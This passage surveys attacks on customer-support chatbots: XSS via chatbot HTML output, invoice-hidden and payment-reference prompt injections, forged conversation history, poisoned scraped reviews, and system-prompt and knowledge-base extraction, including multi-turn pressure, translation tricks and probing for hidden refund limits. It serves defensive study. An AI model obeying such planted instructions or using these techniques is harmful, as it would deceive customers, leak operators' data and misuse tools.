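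Eurostar had instructed its chatbot to format links to help articles in HTML, and the chat window displayed any HTML the chatbot returned. Donald got it to return other, harmless HTML and warned that an attacker could do the same to show a phishing link inside a genuine-looking Eurostar answer. However, the test HTML appeared only in Donald's own browser. mldangelo considers this the clearest bug in the report but rates it as minor, because an attacker gains little from an attack that affects only the attacker. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, rejects reports of such bugs unless they affect other accounts.

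Donald saw, but did not test, a "clear path" from there to other customers, because the server also accepted invented conversation identifiers. Several Hacker News commenters replied, more convincingly, that an attacker would have to guess the long random identifier of someone else's chat. mldangelo mentions a more realistic route, in which a member of the support staff opens the chat and the same reply loads in their browser.

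Lenovo's assistant, Lena, had a weakness of this more serious kind. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a single message led to the theft of session cookies. A session cookie is a token that identifies a logged-in user, and a thief who copies it can often enter the account without a password. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the 400-character message began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications and then asked for the answer in particular formats. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reports that the cookies belonged to human support agents, which would mean that the attack had moved from the customer's browser to the company's staff.

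TechRadar goes further, describing the researchers as "essentially taking over their accounts". Cybernews, whose researchers did the work, lists data theft and the compromise of the support system only as possible consequences. The researchers demonstrated that they could obtain the cookies, but the frequently repeated warnings about attackers spreading through Lenovo's network are predictions. Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident* (2025) dates the discovery to 22 July 2025 and criticises Lenovo for saying so little in public. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reports that Lenovo took steps to protect its systems after Cybernews told it about the flaw.

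A stranger can also supply the code, making the person who opens the chat the victim. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) demonstrated this on the assistant of an unnamed bank that the firm uses for its own business. The assistant could look up transactions and add payees. Within two minutes of first using it, the tester got code to run, but only in the tester's own browser. The firm then hid the code in an invoice as white text on a white page. When the account holder uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran inside the logged-in banking session.

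The demonstration retrieved only the user's e-mail address. The same code could have sent the bank any request that user could make, except where the bank required a second proof of identity. One test conversation also went automatically to a human agent, as might have happened at Lenovo, but Positive Security did not test whether the code ran on the agent's side.

In a second version, the firm split the code between the payment references of two one-cent transfers. These references cannot contain the symbols that HTML needs, so an ordinary banking page would almost certainly have displayed them safely. The model followed the planted instructions to put the symbols back, which removed this protection. The evidence for this version is weaker than for the invoice, because the tester did not want to send many odd transfers through a live bank and instead repeated some of the instructions in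 the chat, which no victim would do.

The bank at first classed the flaw as affecting only the user who typed the message, much as the critics of the Eurostar report did, but Positive Security corrected the misunderstanding. Within two days of the first report, the bank had changed the assistant so that code in a reply reaches the browser as plain text. Positive Security confirmed the change in a quick retest.

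That repair doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack should not defeat it. But the injection itself still works, and the assistant may still give a false answer in plain text. Other testers have found the same fault often enough that it makes sense to check for it first. Willing mentions a chatbot from the supplier Yellow.ai that researchers tricked into producing malicious code in 2025, before the company patched it. In an audit for a client, the French security firm Quarkslab started with an application that displayed images from addresses the model had been told to include. It combined this with ordinary web flaws to gain administrator access.

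### Text from strangers in account records

Blue41's test of bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, required no code. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent two cents to a target account with crafted text in the description field. When the account holder later asked the assistant in the banking app for recent transactions, the software fetched the records, including the crafted text, and added them to the assistant's context. The assistant's answer then included a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again.

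This message appeared inside the bank's own app, in answer to the customer's question, and could refer to real transactions. An e-mail with the same request would come from an unfamiliar sender and might address the customer wrongly. The assistant didn't need a tool that moves money, because the customer would take the harmful step. Limiting an assistant to reading records therefore doesn't fully protect customers.

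According to Vissers and Van hamme, one of the company's filters caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one looked too much like ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it alone. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models resist planted commands mostly when these resemble known attacks. A filter that reads one payment reference at a time has even less context than the model, which also sees the rest of the conversation.

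Blue41 carried out the attack as a controlled demonstration, so no customer lost money or gave away a password. The report does not name the assistant or give a success rate or number of attempts, and Blue41 did not test whether customers would believe the message. Finn, bunq's support assistant, handles around 97 percent of support activity, according to bunq's figures reported in CX Today's *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*. If Finn was the target, Blue41 attacked the assistant that most customers use when they seek help from bunq.

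The two companies discussed giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in answers and monitoring the assistant for unusual behaviour. They then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the vulnerability, but Vissers and Van hamme do not say what bunq changed. Removing the description field would be the most thorough of the four measures, but the assistant needs that field to tell customers what a payment was for. Banning outside links would block the usual kind of phishing page but not a false telephone number. Blue41 sells monitoring, and another version of the report, on its website, omits the bank's name and ends with an invitation to book an introduction.

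Text in a shared knowledge base can reach every customer who asks a relevant question, whereas a payment reference reaches only one account holder. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an outsider's text can get into the knowledge base. Some operators fill it using software that copies pages from the company's website at regular intervals. If the website includes a customer forum and the software does not distinguish official pages from comments, it stores a stranger's comment as a company document. In their example, the comment advertised a discount code that did not exist. The assistant cited the comment to customers who asked about discounts, and the screen used by support staff showed the citation like that of any other internal document.

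Staff would have trouble noticing the false discount, since the usual way to check an assistant's answer is to compare it with its source, and here the two agreed. An operator can prevent this particular case fairly easily by leaving the forum out of the knowledge base, but the assistant then can't draw on any useful advice customers have posted there.

### The wrong verified identity

Many companies offer support by chat, e-mail and telephone, and verify identity differently in each channel. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, examined what happens when an assistant acts on an identity other than the verified one. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's article reports that some assistants sent an account holder's private data to someone else. In one case, a company's own support address sent the victim a phishing message.

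Suppose the fictional telephone company lets its assistant answer e-mail. The mail system checks that a message's sender is entitled to use a certain address. The assistant then reads the message, works out which customer it concerns and opens that customer's account. If the two steps rely on different information, the mail system can correctly verify a stranger and the assistant can open someone else's account, even if both programs work as designed. In another of the article's cases, the attacker logged in legitimately but still received a victim's profile because two programs interpreted the same address differently.

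A company's support channels can also differ in how well they protect accounts. The chat may allow only a few guesses at a one-time code, while the telephone line asks for something much easier to guess and lets the caller start again. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over one account because the telephone system accepted the last four digits of a social security number, which have only 10,000 possible combinations. The chat's limit on guesses did not protect the account, because it could also be reached by telephone.

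The assistant makes this fault more dangerous because it connects channels that used to lead to separate teams, and because it accepts an identity stated in free text where an older program would have required a customer number and a login. As with Meta's recovery tool, little of this depends on confusing a language model, and the fix is for the software to act only on the identity it has verified.

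The bounties are fairly good evidence that at least some of these faults were real, since the companies that paid would have saved money by rejecting the reports. But the article gives only one total, not broken down by technique or company, leaves most of the targets anonymous, and presents several of the attacks as illustrations. Google declined to fix one reported problem with the assistant in its Chrome browser. Intigriti also has an interest in the subject, and the article ends by inviting readers to try its bounty programmes.

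Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use their findings to question the common safeguard of having an employee approve whatever the assistant proposes. An e-mail can carry more than one version of its content, so the employee may see a harmless request while the assistant reads different text. A support thread can also mislead, as in one example where the attacker typed what looked like an earlier message from the company approving a $4,200 refund. The support software displayed it as a genuine approval, and the assistant treated the refund as authorised. The article names no company and does not make clear whether any money was paid. An employee who looked for the approval in the billing system, which customers cannot edit, would not have found one.

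## A measurement of chatbots on 10,000 websites

To find out how common a fault is, Kaya and colleagues studied 17 chatbot plugins rather than one company's assistant. These plugins are ready-made packages that add a language-model chatbot to a website, and the researchers found them on 10,417 sites. Sites with the same plugin run much the same code, so one vendor's mistake can affect thousands of operators who have never heard of prompt injection.

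### Finding the chatbots and checking that they worked

Seven of the plugins were for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. The other ten work on any site, usually by subscription. The researchers left out plugins that hardly anyone used or that they could not run on their own test site. They also left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which they considered generally less prone to these faults but did not test. The results therefore apply much more to small businesses and organisations than to banks or airlines.

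Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's HTML. The researchers searched for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that then covered 38.3 million registered domains. By the April 2025 edition, the number of sites with a marker had grown to 17,474. Most were obscure, but the 2024 list included local governments, universities and international airports.

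A marker on a site does not prove that its chatbot works. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the list and found a visible chatbot on 162 and a working one on 125. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot. WordPress plugins failed most often, because the site's owner has to arrange and pay for access to the model, and many had used up their OpenAI quota. Later papers quote the larger number without this qualification. For example, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) puts such chatbots on more than 10,000 websites, though growth since 2024 has probably made that true.

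The researchers looked for faults mainly on their own test site. Every request to a live chatbot included their contact details, and the address it came from led to a page that described the study and offered an opt-out. They used temporary sessions, did not share the data and never posted text on anyone's website. They did most of the live testing on the most popular plugin, which they call P1, partly because its vendor runs a bug-bounty programme. The opt-out was weaker than consent because site owners could use it only after noticing the test, and P1's dashboard did not display the forged messages the test relied on.

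### Forged conversation history

Eight of the 17 plugins relied on the visitor's browser to store the conversation. With each new question, the browser sent back some or all of the earlier messages, and the plugin passed them to the model without checking that they were part of the real conversation.

Suppose the fictional telephone company used one of these plugins. A customer with a little technical knowledge could intercept the browser's request and add a message, labelled as the assistant's, that agrees to waive the late fee. The model would treat this as its own earlier output. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages, which would let the customer add a rule with the same label as the company's real ones. Eurostar's chatbot had a similar weakness, which suggests that larger companies can make this mistake too.

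Training a model to rank system messages above users' messages works as a defense only if outsiders can't write system messages, and a plugin that accepts forged labels lets them. The operator would also have trouble detecting the forgery, since none of the eight dashboards showed any sign of it. Someone reviewing the telephone company's chats would see the assistant waive the fee for no apparent reason.

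Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 randomly chosen sites that used P1. When they asked for the system prompt directly, 1 percent of the chatbots disclosed it. A forged system message raised this to 56 percent and a forged assistant message to 55 percent. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 chatbots, or 73 percent. The comparison overstates the effect of forgery alone, because the forged messages also contained a cover story that the direct request lacked. The researchers had no original prompts to check the replies against, so they counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like an operator's instructions.

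### The prompts and tools in use

Most of the extracted prompts contained nothing worth hiding. About three quarters were small variations on known templates, mainly P1's own, and 31 percent were exact copies. The usual changes were a name for the chatbot, the company's address or a different tone. An attacker could have read nearly the same text in the vendor's documentation, which supports mldangelo's view that a leaked prompt often does little harm. But because the prompts are so similar, a message that defeats the template on one site will probably defeat it on many others.

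About 97 percent of the prompts included an instruction to refuse off-topic questions. Operators have a financial reason to include it, because they pay for every answer.

P1 began to support tools in February 2025, and by April 144 chatbots had at least one switched on, or only about 2 percent of the sites with the plugin. The researchers could count them without querying the chatbots because P1 leaked the list of active tools in the page's code. Web search was the most common tool, on 43 chatbots, followed by appointment booking on 40. Ten chatbots could post to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

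Another 42 chatbots had custom tools written by the site's developers. The leaked descriptions suggested that these tools could look up orders, query databases and help recover passwords. Attackers abused password recovery on Instagram, and it is unknown whether these smaller sites check the requester's identity properly. Kaya and colleagues did not try the custom tools because doing so could have changed a live system.

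### Off-topic tasks and misused tools

To measure what forgery adds, the researchers built their own assistant from 35 product pages of a water bottle company. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released in 2024 and 2025, with three system prompts. The first had no strict rule against unrelated work, the second forbade tasks outside the assistant's role, and the third also explicitly banned programming. The first two were based on templates that each accounted for about a third of the prompts found on live sites.

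Each attack tried to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, write a short computer program, or misuse a tool that notified staff on Slack. The tool was supposed to post to a specific channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker wanted it to post a link of their choice to a channel the whole organisation reads, where an employee might click it.

The researchers sent the crafted instructions in a forged system message, a forged assistant message, or an ordinary user message. They made ten attempts with each combination. The table gives attack success rates averaged across the models. The system column covers only OpenAI's five models, because the others did not accept extra system messages.

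| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Hardened, with a ban on programming | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Hardened, with a ban on programming | 24% | 15% | 0% |
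| Misuse the Slack tool | Loose | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Hardened, with a ban on programming | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forged history as three- to eightfold. For unauthorised tasks such as programming, they give success rates of 25 to 100 percent when a plugin breaks the role boundaries, against 0 to 25 percent when it keeps them. These ranges are rough. The 25 percent lower bound for plugins that break the boundaries fits forged system messages, but forged assistant messages succeeded only 15 percent of the time against the strictest prompt.

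The averages also combine very different results from different companies' models. Google's three Gemini models misused the Slack tool every time after an ordinary user message, so a forged system message could not raise the rate. OpenAI's models misused it in at most 2 percent of attempts after an ordinary user message, but in 30 to 60 percent after a forged system message. The plugin fault therefore increased misuse most in models whose training otherwise prevented it.

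Hardening the prompt had a clear effect on programming. Ordinary messages had some success under the loose prompt, nearly all of it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none under the hardened prompts. Hardening did not protect the Slack tool. The success rate with forged messages even rose, although with ten attempts per model, a change in one or two models can shift the average substantially.

The likely reason is that a hardened prompt rules out unrelated tasks, while a tool's instructions cover a task that is part of the assistant's job. Writing a program is clearly outside a bottle seller's job, but posting to Slack is part of it, and the attacker changes only the channel and the content. At the telephone company, a ban on unrelated work would stop the assistant from writing code but not from refunding 200 pounds, because refunds are part of its job. The prompt would need a separate rule on amounts,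 which would be open to the same kind of attack.

These results may understate what an attacker could achieve. The researchers wrote five versions of each attack with ChatGPT's help and kept the one that did best in a short trial. In a smaller test, blunt commands and commands to ignore earlier instructions gave broadly similar results. Commands to ignore earlier instructions were the least effective, probably because models have been trained to resist that wording.

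### Customers' reviews with the company's authority

Many plugins fill the knowledge base using a scraper like the one Ayoub and De Ceukelaire described, which copies the operator's own website and keeps only the visible text. In tests, the scrapers of 15 plugins collected customers' reviews and comments along with the company's product descriptions. Stripping out the HTML also removed the page structure that might have distinguished the customers' text from the company's.

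The plugins also added this text to the context under different message roles. Only one of the 15 used the tool role, which carries the least authority. Seven used the system role, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the operator's rules, and the rest used the assistant or user role. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these classifications may be wrong.

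To find out how many shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the shops, and 36 displayed these on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 shops' chatbots about something a customer had written, such as why a named reviewer was unhappy with a product. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the reviews.

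That is 13 percent of the shops, or just over a third of those that displayed reviews. With a sample of only 100, the true share could be roughly 8 to 21 percent, and the sample covers only one plugin. The true share may also be higher than 13 percent because the researchers asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The figure measures exposure, not whether an injection would have worked on those 13 sites, which the researchers could not have tested without planting one.

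The researchers tested the attack on their own water-bottle assistant instead. A rival company posts a review that tells the assistant to search the web for the rival's brand and show the results. The review opens with the product's name so that a knowledge base search will find it. An honest customer then asks about the product, and the attack succeeds if the assistant runs the web search and gives the customer the rival's links.

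The attack succeeded in 28 to 41 percent of attempts when the software appended the review to the system prompt, as P1 probably does, and in 6 to 13 percent when it passed the review under the tool role. Correct labelling prevented most of the attacks, but not all, even with a hardened prompt. Tags marking the text as retrieved material helped with OpenAI's models but hardly at all with Google's.

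More capable models did worse when the review was part of the system prompt. With the loose prompt and no tags, six of the 11 models never obeyed the review, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, obeyed it in at least half of the ten attempts, and sometimes in all of them. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models being better at following instructions in a system prompt. Upgrading the model could therefore have made the shop less safe. All 11 models now have successors with more training against injection, so a new test would be needed to show whether this still holds.

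### Repairs by the researchers and the vendors

A plugin can prevent forged history by storing the conversation on a server. If it has to leave the messages in the browser, it can add a digital signature to each one, which a visitor cannot forge without the server's secret key. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested integrity checks on stored conversations and caught all 126 alterations on each model they tried, with no false alarms. These checks detect only changes to the record, so they will accept a crafted instruction that a customer typed into the chat.

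Kaya and colleagues also suggested keeping the history in Threads, a feature of OpenAI's Assistants API. That advice is out of date because OpenAI shut the API down on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*, which points developers to a replacement. Plugins that depended on the API have had to be rebuilt, and vendors may have fixed or introduced flaws in how they store conversations.

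To deal with scraped reviews, the researchers built a prototype called UGCBuster. It groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML and uses a language model to identify which groups look like visitors' work, based on signs such as usernames and dates. The operator can then exclude those parts of the page from the knowledge base. In a small but promising trial on 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

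The paper's second prototype uses a language model to rewrite a tool's instructions to include explicit rules against hijacking, such as one that limits the Slack tool to its preset channel. Attack success rates fell by 40 to 75 percent, so at least a quarter of the attacks that had worked before still did. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference noted that neither prototype had been tested against strong adaptive attacks. If a tool may use only one channel, the operator's software could set it instead of letting the model choose.

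The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. P1's vendor had moved its message handling to the server by December and rewritten its prompt templates, which now forbid programming. The vendor of the second most popular plugin added a warning to the log but left the flaw in place, saying that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The other six had not fixed it when the paper appeared. In the April 2025 count, the seven unfixed plugins were on roughly 5,700 sites.

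Kaya and colleagues reported the risk from scraped reviews to the vendors of the two most popular plugins, but neither acted on it. Even without injection, four plugins sent the system prompt to the browser in plain text, and one exposed the site owner's OpenAI key, which anyone could have used to run up the owner's bill.

### What later measurements add

Measurements from 2026 cover related questions but not the same plugins, and in November Giovanny and colleagues still cited the original counts as the evidence from live systems. The most useful 2026 study for scraped reviews is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, in which Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions to AI systems that people had already placed on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl for known phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

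Site operators had placed about 80 percent of these, many of them to deter companies from scraping their pages. Only 220, or 1.8 percent, were in comments and other user contributions, the route that threatens a shop's assistant. Support assistants were the main targets of attempts to steal data, but the researchers found only 13 such attempts. So in late 2025, attackers seem to have made little use of the weakness Kaya and colleagues described. However, a search for known phrases will miss a carefully worded review, and Common Crawl does not include pages behind a login.

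Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models obeyed 3.9 percent of the time when given plain text, which is what the plugins' scrapers produce, and 1.1 percent of the time when given the HTML. Part of the difference arose because some models could not handle long HTML pages and gave no answer, but models could also see from the HTML, and not from the plain text, that many of the injections were hidden on the page. The low rates reflect the crude commands people had posted, so they are a poor guide to what a determined competitor could do.

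Google (2026) ran its own scan of Common Crawl and left social media for a later study. According to SecurityWeek, Google found no especially sophisticated attacks but counted 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Better evidence that people want free computing from other companies' chatbots comes from *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to language models so that other programs can use it, 93 percent of them created in 2026. Most drew on general services such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but the paper also cites ChipotlAI Max, which runs a coding tool on Chipotle's support assistant, Pepper. If it works as described, Chipotle was wrong to deny that Pepper uses generative AI, even if the viral screenshot of Pepper writing code was fake.

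A law professor told Gizmodo that Chipotle would struggle to prove damages, because the project hardly affects its costs. A small shop with a WordPress plugin is more vulnerable because it pays for the model through its own account. A stranger who used up the quota would stop the chatbot from answering the shop's customers.

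## Experiments on extracting hidden instructions and internal documents

Kaya and colleagues could not check the system prompts they extracted from live websites against the originals, which only the operators had. Researchers who write the hidden prompt themselves can make that comparison, but they still have to decide how close a copy must be to count as a leak. The published success rates depend heavily on that decision.

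### Telling a leak from an invention

A model asked for its instructions may refuse, reproduce them, or make up something plausible. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) proposed two ways to score the result. An exact match requires every sentence of the true prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. The looser measure finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and requires it to cover at least 90 percent of the prompt. This measure can mislead. If the fictional telephone company's prompt had 200 words, a copy that left out only the ten-word sentence on the goodwill limit would pass.

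A real attacker cannot check an extracted prompt against the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore sent up to 105 differently worded requests for each prompt and compared the replies, reasoning that true prompts would be more consistent across replies than invented ones. They trained a small model on 16,000 earlier replies to estimate how much of the true prompt each reply contained. Its high-confidence guesses were right more than 90 percent of the time for most of the models tested.

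By the looser measure, the attack recovered between 68 and 95 percent of prompts on 11 models of the time. On GPT-4, it recovered 86 percent and cost less than a dollar per prompt. Nobody had told these models to keep their prompts secret, so the rates apply to operators who have taken no precautions.

Zhang and colleagues then added an output filter that blanked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. This stopped the original attack completely on the three models they tried. The filter was much less effective when they asked the models to disguise the text, usually by putting a symbol between the words. The smallest model they tested could barely follow that request, but the largest, Llama-2-chat-70B, still leaked 68 to 80 percent of its prompts. Translation also worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had instructions not to discuss its prompt. It refused a request in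 English but disclosed the prompt in Japanese.

A filter that compared meanings instead of words should catch more translations of the prompt. But it would be harder for it to distinguish leaks from legitimate answers, because the telephone company's prompt also contains the late fee, which the assistant often has to explain to customers.

### Asking a second time

Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, found that testing with a single request greatly understates the risk. They asked ten models a question about a news, legal, medical or financial document and added a request for the hidden text. They then told the model it had forgotten to do as it was told, and repeated the request. The average success rate rose from 17.7 percent after the first message to 86.2 percent after the second. For GPT-4, it rose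 from 1.6 to 99.9 percent.

The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user challenges them. A smaller comparison supports this explanation: the success rate was 87 percent when the second message included both the complaint and the repeated request, but 47 percent when it only repeated the request.

The reported leak rate after the first message is probably too high. Agarwal and colleagues checked 200 replies by hand and found that only 64 percent of the leaks their software had flagged after the first message were real, compared with 96 percent after the second. The software missed no real leaks in the sample, so its errors would have inflated the count, although the researchers conclude that it underestimates leakage. The true increase between the two messages may be larger than reported.

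The experiments also tested seven defences. Telling the model to treat its prompt as sensitive cut the success rate of second-message attacks on commercial models by 50 percentage points, to about 32 percent. Having another model rewrite each customer message almost eliminated leaks in response to the first message, because the rewriting kept the genuine question and dropped the rest. The second message contained only the attack, with no genuine question to keep, and about half of those attempts still worked. All seven defences together reduced the second-message success rate to 5.3 percent on commercial models, but only to about 60 percent on open ones.

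All of these models are now old, but attacks spread over a conversation are still hard to defend against. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each incoming message for signs of extraction. It catches plain requests efficiently but is weaker against an attacker who adapts over several messages.

### Rates on models from 2025 and 2026

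In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 100 percent success rate in extracting instructions from 41 commercial models, but they classify only 2 percent of the extracted prompts as verbatim. A coding agent questioned each model in up to 20 attempts, choosing among 28 techniques according to what had worked so far. Because the original instructions were mostly unavailable, the researchers counted an extraction as successful when a model's descriptions of its instructions agreed closely enough with one another. About 29 percent of the results contained detailed rules, while the other 68 percent gave little more than the model's identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

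Agreement across repeated attempts is poor evidence that such generic text comes from a hidden prompt. A model trained to be helpful and harmless will probably describe itself that way every time, whether or not it has one. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, where the caller normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had little to reveal. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, which shows that a model can give a wrong answer consistently.

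The method can recover real prompts. The prompt it extracted from Grok scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the text xAI had published. But the evidence falls well short of supporting the claim that it succeeded on all 41 models.

The more useful part of the paper for operators is a test on four models with known prompts (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast). With no protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this to 0.676, and a long description of known extraction techniques lowered it to 0.587. It is hard to tell from these scores how much text leaked, because any two prompts for the same kind of assistant would probably score well above zero. But the scores suggest that the usual one-line instruction does very little against a persistent attacker.

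Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided the problem of models inventing prompts by hiding a random 16-character code in the system prompt. They counted an extraction as successful only if the exact code appeared, since no model could guess it. The prompt instructed the model never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Another 50 did not reveal the code and 17 could not be tested, so the extraction succeeded on about 86 percent of the models that responded.

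This measures how many models a patient attacker can beat at least once, not how often an attempt succeeds. The agent could keep trying, and at one stage it worked alone for about five and a half hours. The catalogue also includes many small models and role-play models that few companies would use for customer support, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those that revealed the code.

More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, usually French. The campaign began with translation requests and stopped testing each model after the first successful attack, so this result does not show that French is especially effective. Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might guard a password or a card number better than a meaningless code.

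A test that requires an exact code can miss leaks of business rules. An assistant that says refunds "rarely go above thirty pounds" has leaked the telephone company's rule without repeating any of its text. Measures of word overlap can also give high scores to false copies. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the meetings. A false copy that told the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on a standard overlap measure, while a correct paraphrase scored 27.

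Li and colleagues instead measured the share of the prompt's key terms, such as tool names and constraints, that the attacker recovered. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, their automated attack recovered 31 percent of these terms, compared with 17 percent for direct requests. Extraction became harder as prompts grew longer and more structured, and harder again when the application hid the model's reasoning and tool calls from users. Customers seldom need to see either, so an operator can hide them with little downside.

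### Documents in the knowledge base

Passages retrieved from the knowledge base are in the same context as the system prompt, so the model can repeat them just as easily. Crafted text may override an instruction to use a passage without quoting it, so an operator should assume that a customer can read every passage the software retrieves for them.

Agarwal and colleagues placed two retrieved documents next to the instructions in each prompt and recorded whether the instructions, the documents or both leaked. The table adds the cases where both leaked to those where only one did.

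| Models | Message | Documents leaked | Instructions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | First | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| | Second | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Open | First | 15.8% | 5.6% |
| | Second | 80.3% | 77.5% |

Documents leaked somewhat more often than instructions after the first message, and about as often after the second. A company that protects only its system prompt therefore leaves the staff articles in the assistant's context exposed.

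Copying a whole knowledge base takes more work, because the model can repeat only what the search returns. According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), each query must make the search return documents the attacker does not yet have, then make the model reproduce them faithfully. Attackers therefore combine text that steers the search with an instruction to repeat the results. The instruction can stay the same, so most of the effort goes into the steering text.

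Methods of steering have improved. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that random snippets of web text could extract documents even when the attacker knew nothing about the collection. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues used an agent that read each leaked passage to decide what to search for next. At the telephone company, a leaked article on disputed bills might mention a special offer for customers who threaten to leave, and the agent would then ask about that offer.

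*ALDEN* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know what a document collection is about from those who do not. A telephone company's customers are in the first group, since they know it has documents on late fees, contracts and cancellations.

Attackers can extract information without asking the model to repeat anything. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists one attack that gathers the content of documents without explicitly trying to override the model's rules, and others that only test whether a particular document is in the collection. In one of these tests, the attacker asks questions that the assistant can answer only if it has the document. If the telephone company stored old complaints in its knowledge base, this could reveal that a specific person had complained, even if the assistant never quoted the complaint. A filter that looks for requests to repeat text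 would probably let such questions through.

The better remedy is to apply permissions before the search. The software takes the customer's identity from the login, determines which documents that customer may read, and searches only those. No wording can extract another customer's complaint, because the complaint never enters the context. Tests for its presence fail for the same reason. The permission check has to cover every passage, since software that splits documents into passages can easily drop the original's access restrictions.

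Permissions cannot protect a document that the assistant needs to answer every customer. If the assistant uses the staff article on disputed bills to answer an ordinary customer, that customer can in effect read the article. The company could write a version it would be willing to publish, or leave the article out and accept vaguer answers.

### Whether agents recognise a confidential request

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice when a customer asks for something confidential. The agents could query a simulated company's invented records, which were held in Salesforce, the researchers' employer. The test requests were for other customers' personal details, internal figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. The right response was always to refuse.

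With the standard instructions, the nine models refused between 0 and 2.9 percent of these requests. The researchers then added guidelines that told the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. Refusal rates in single exchanges rose, ranging from 1.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 62.9 percent for GPT-4o mini. The guidelines generally worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused 47.9 percent of requests.

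Huang and colleagues' results show that the effect of confidentiality guidelines on task performance varied between models, although they conclude that confidentiality reduces it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent under the guidelines, but GPT-4o mini's score did not change in single exchanges, even though its refusals increased the most.

The refusal rates also do not measure how often the agents disclosed data. An agent that searched for a customer's telephone number and failed to find it had not refused, so it counted against the model just as a disclosure would. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their successors may well do better. But a request often contains little evidence of whether an agent should refuse it. A question about someone's order history is routine from a member of staff but improper from a stranger,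 and software that can check who has logged in is much better able to tell them apart.

### Working out a rule without reading it

A customer can learn the telephone company's goodwill limit even if the assistant never quotes its instructions. Suppose a customer calls the late fee a nuisance and the assistant offers 10 pounds. In a new chat, the customer mentions a lost job and the offer rises to 20. A serious illness raises it to 30. If an even worse story also gets 30, that is probably the limit.

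Asking about amounts is quicker. If the limit is a whole number of pounds below 100 and the assistant answers consistently, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. These chats don't resemble an attack, and an output filter has nothing to remove because the replies contain only offers the company is willing to make.

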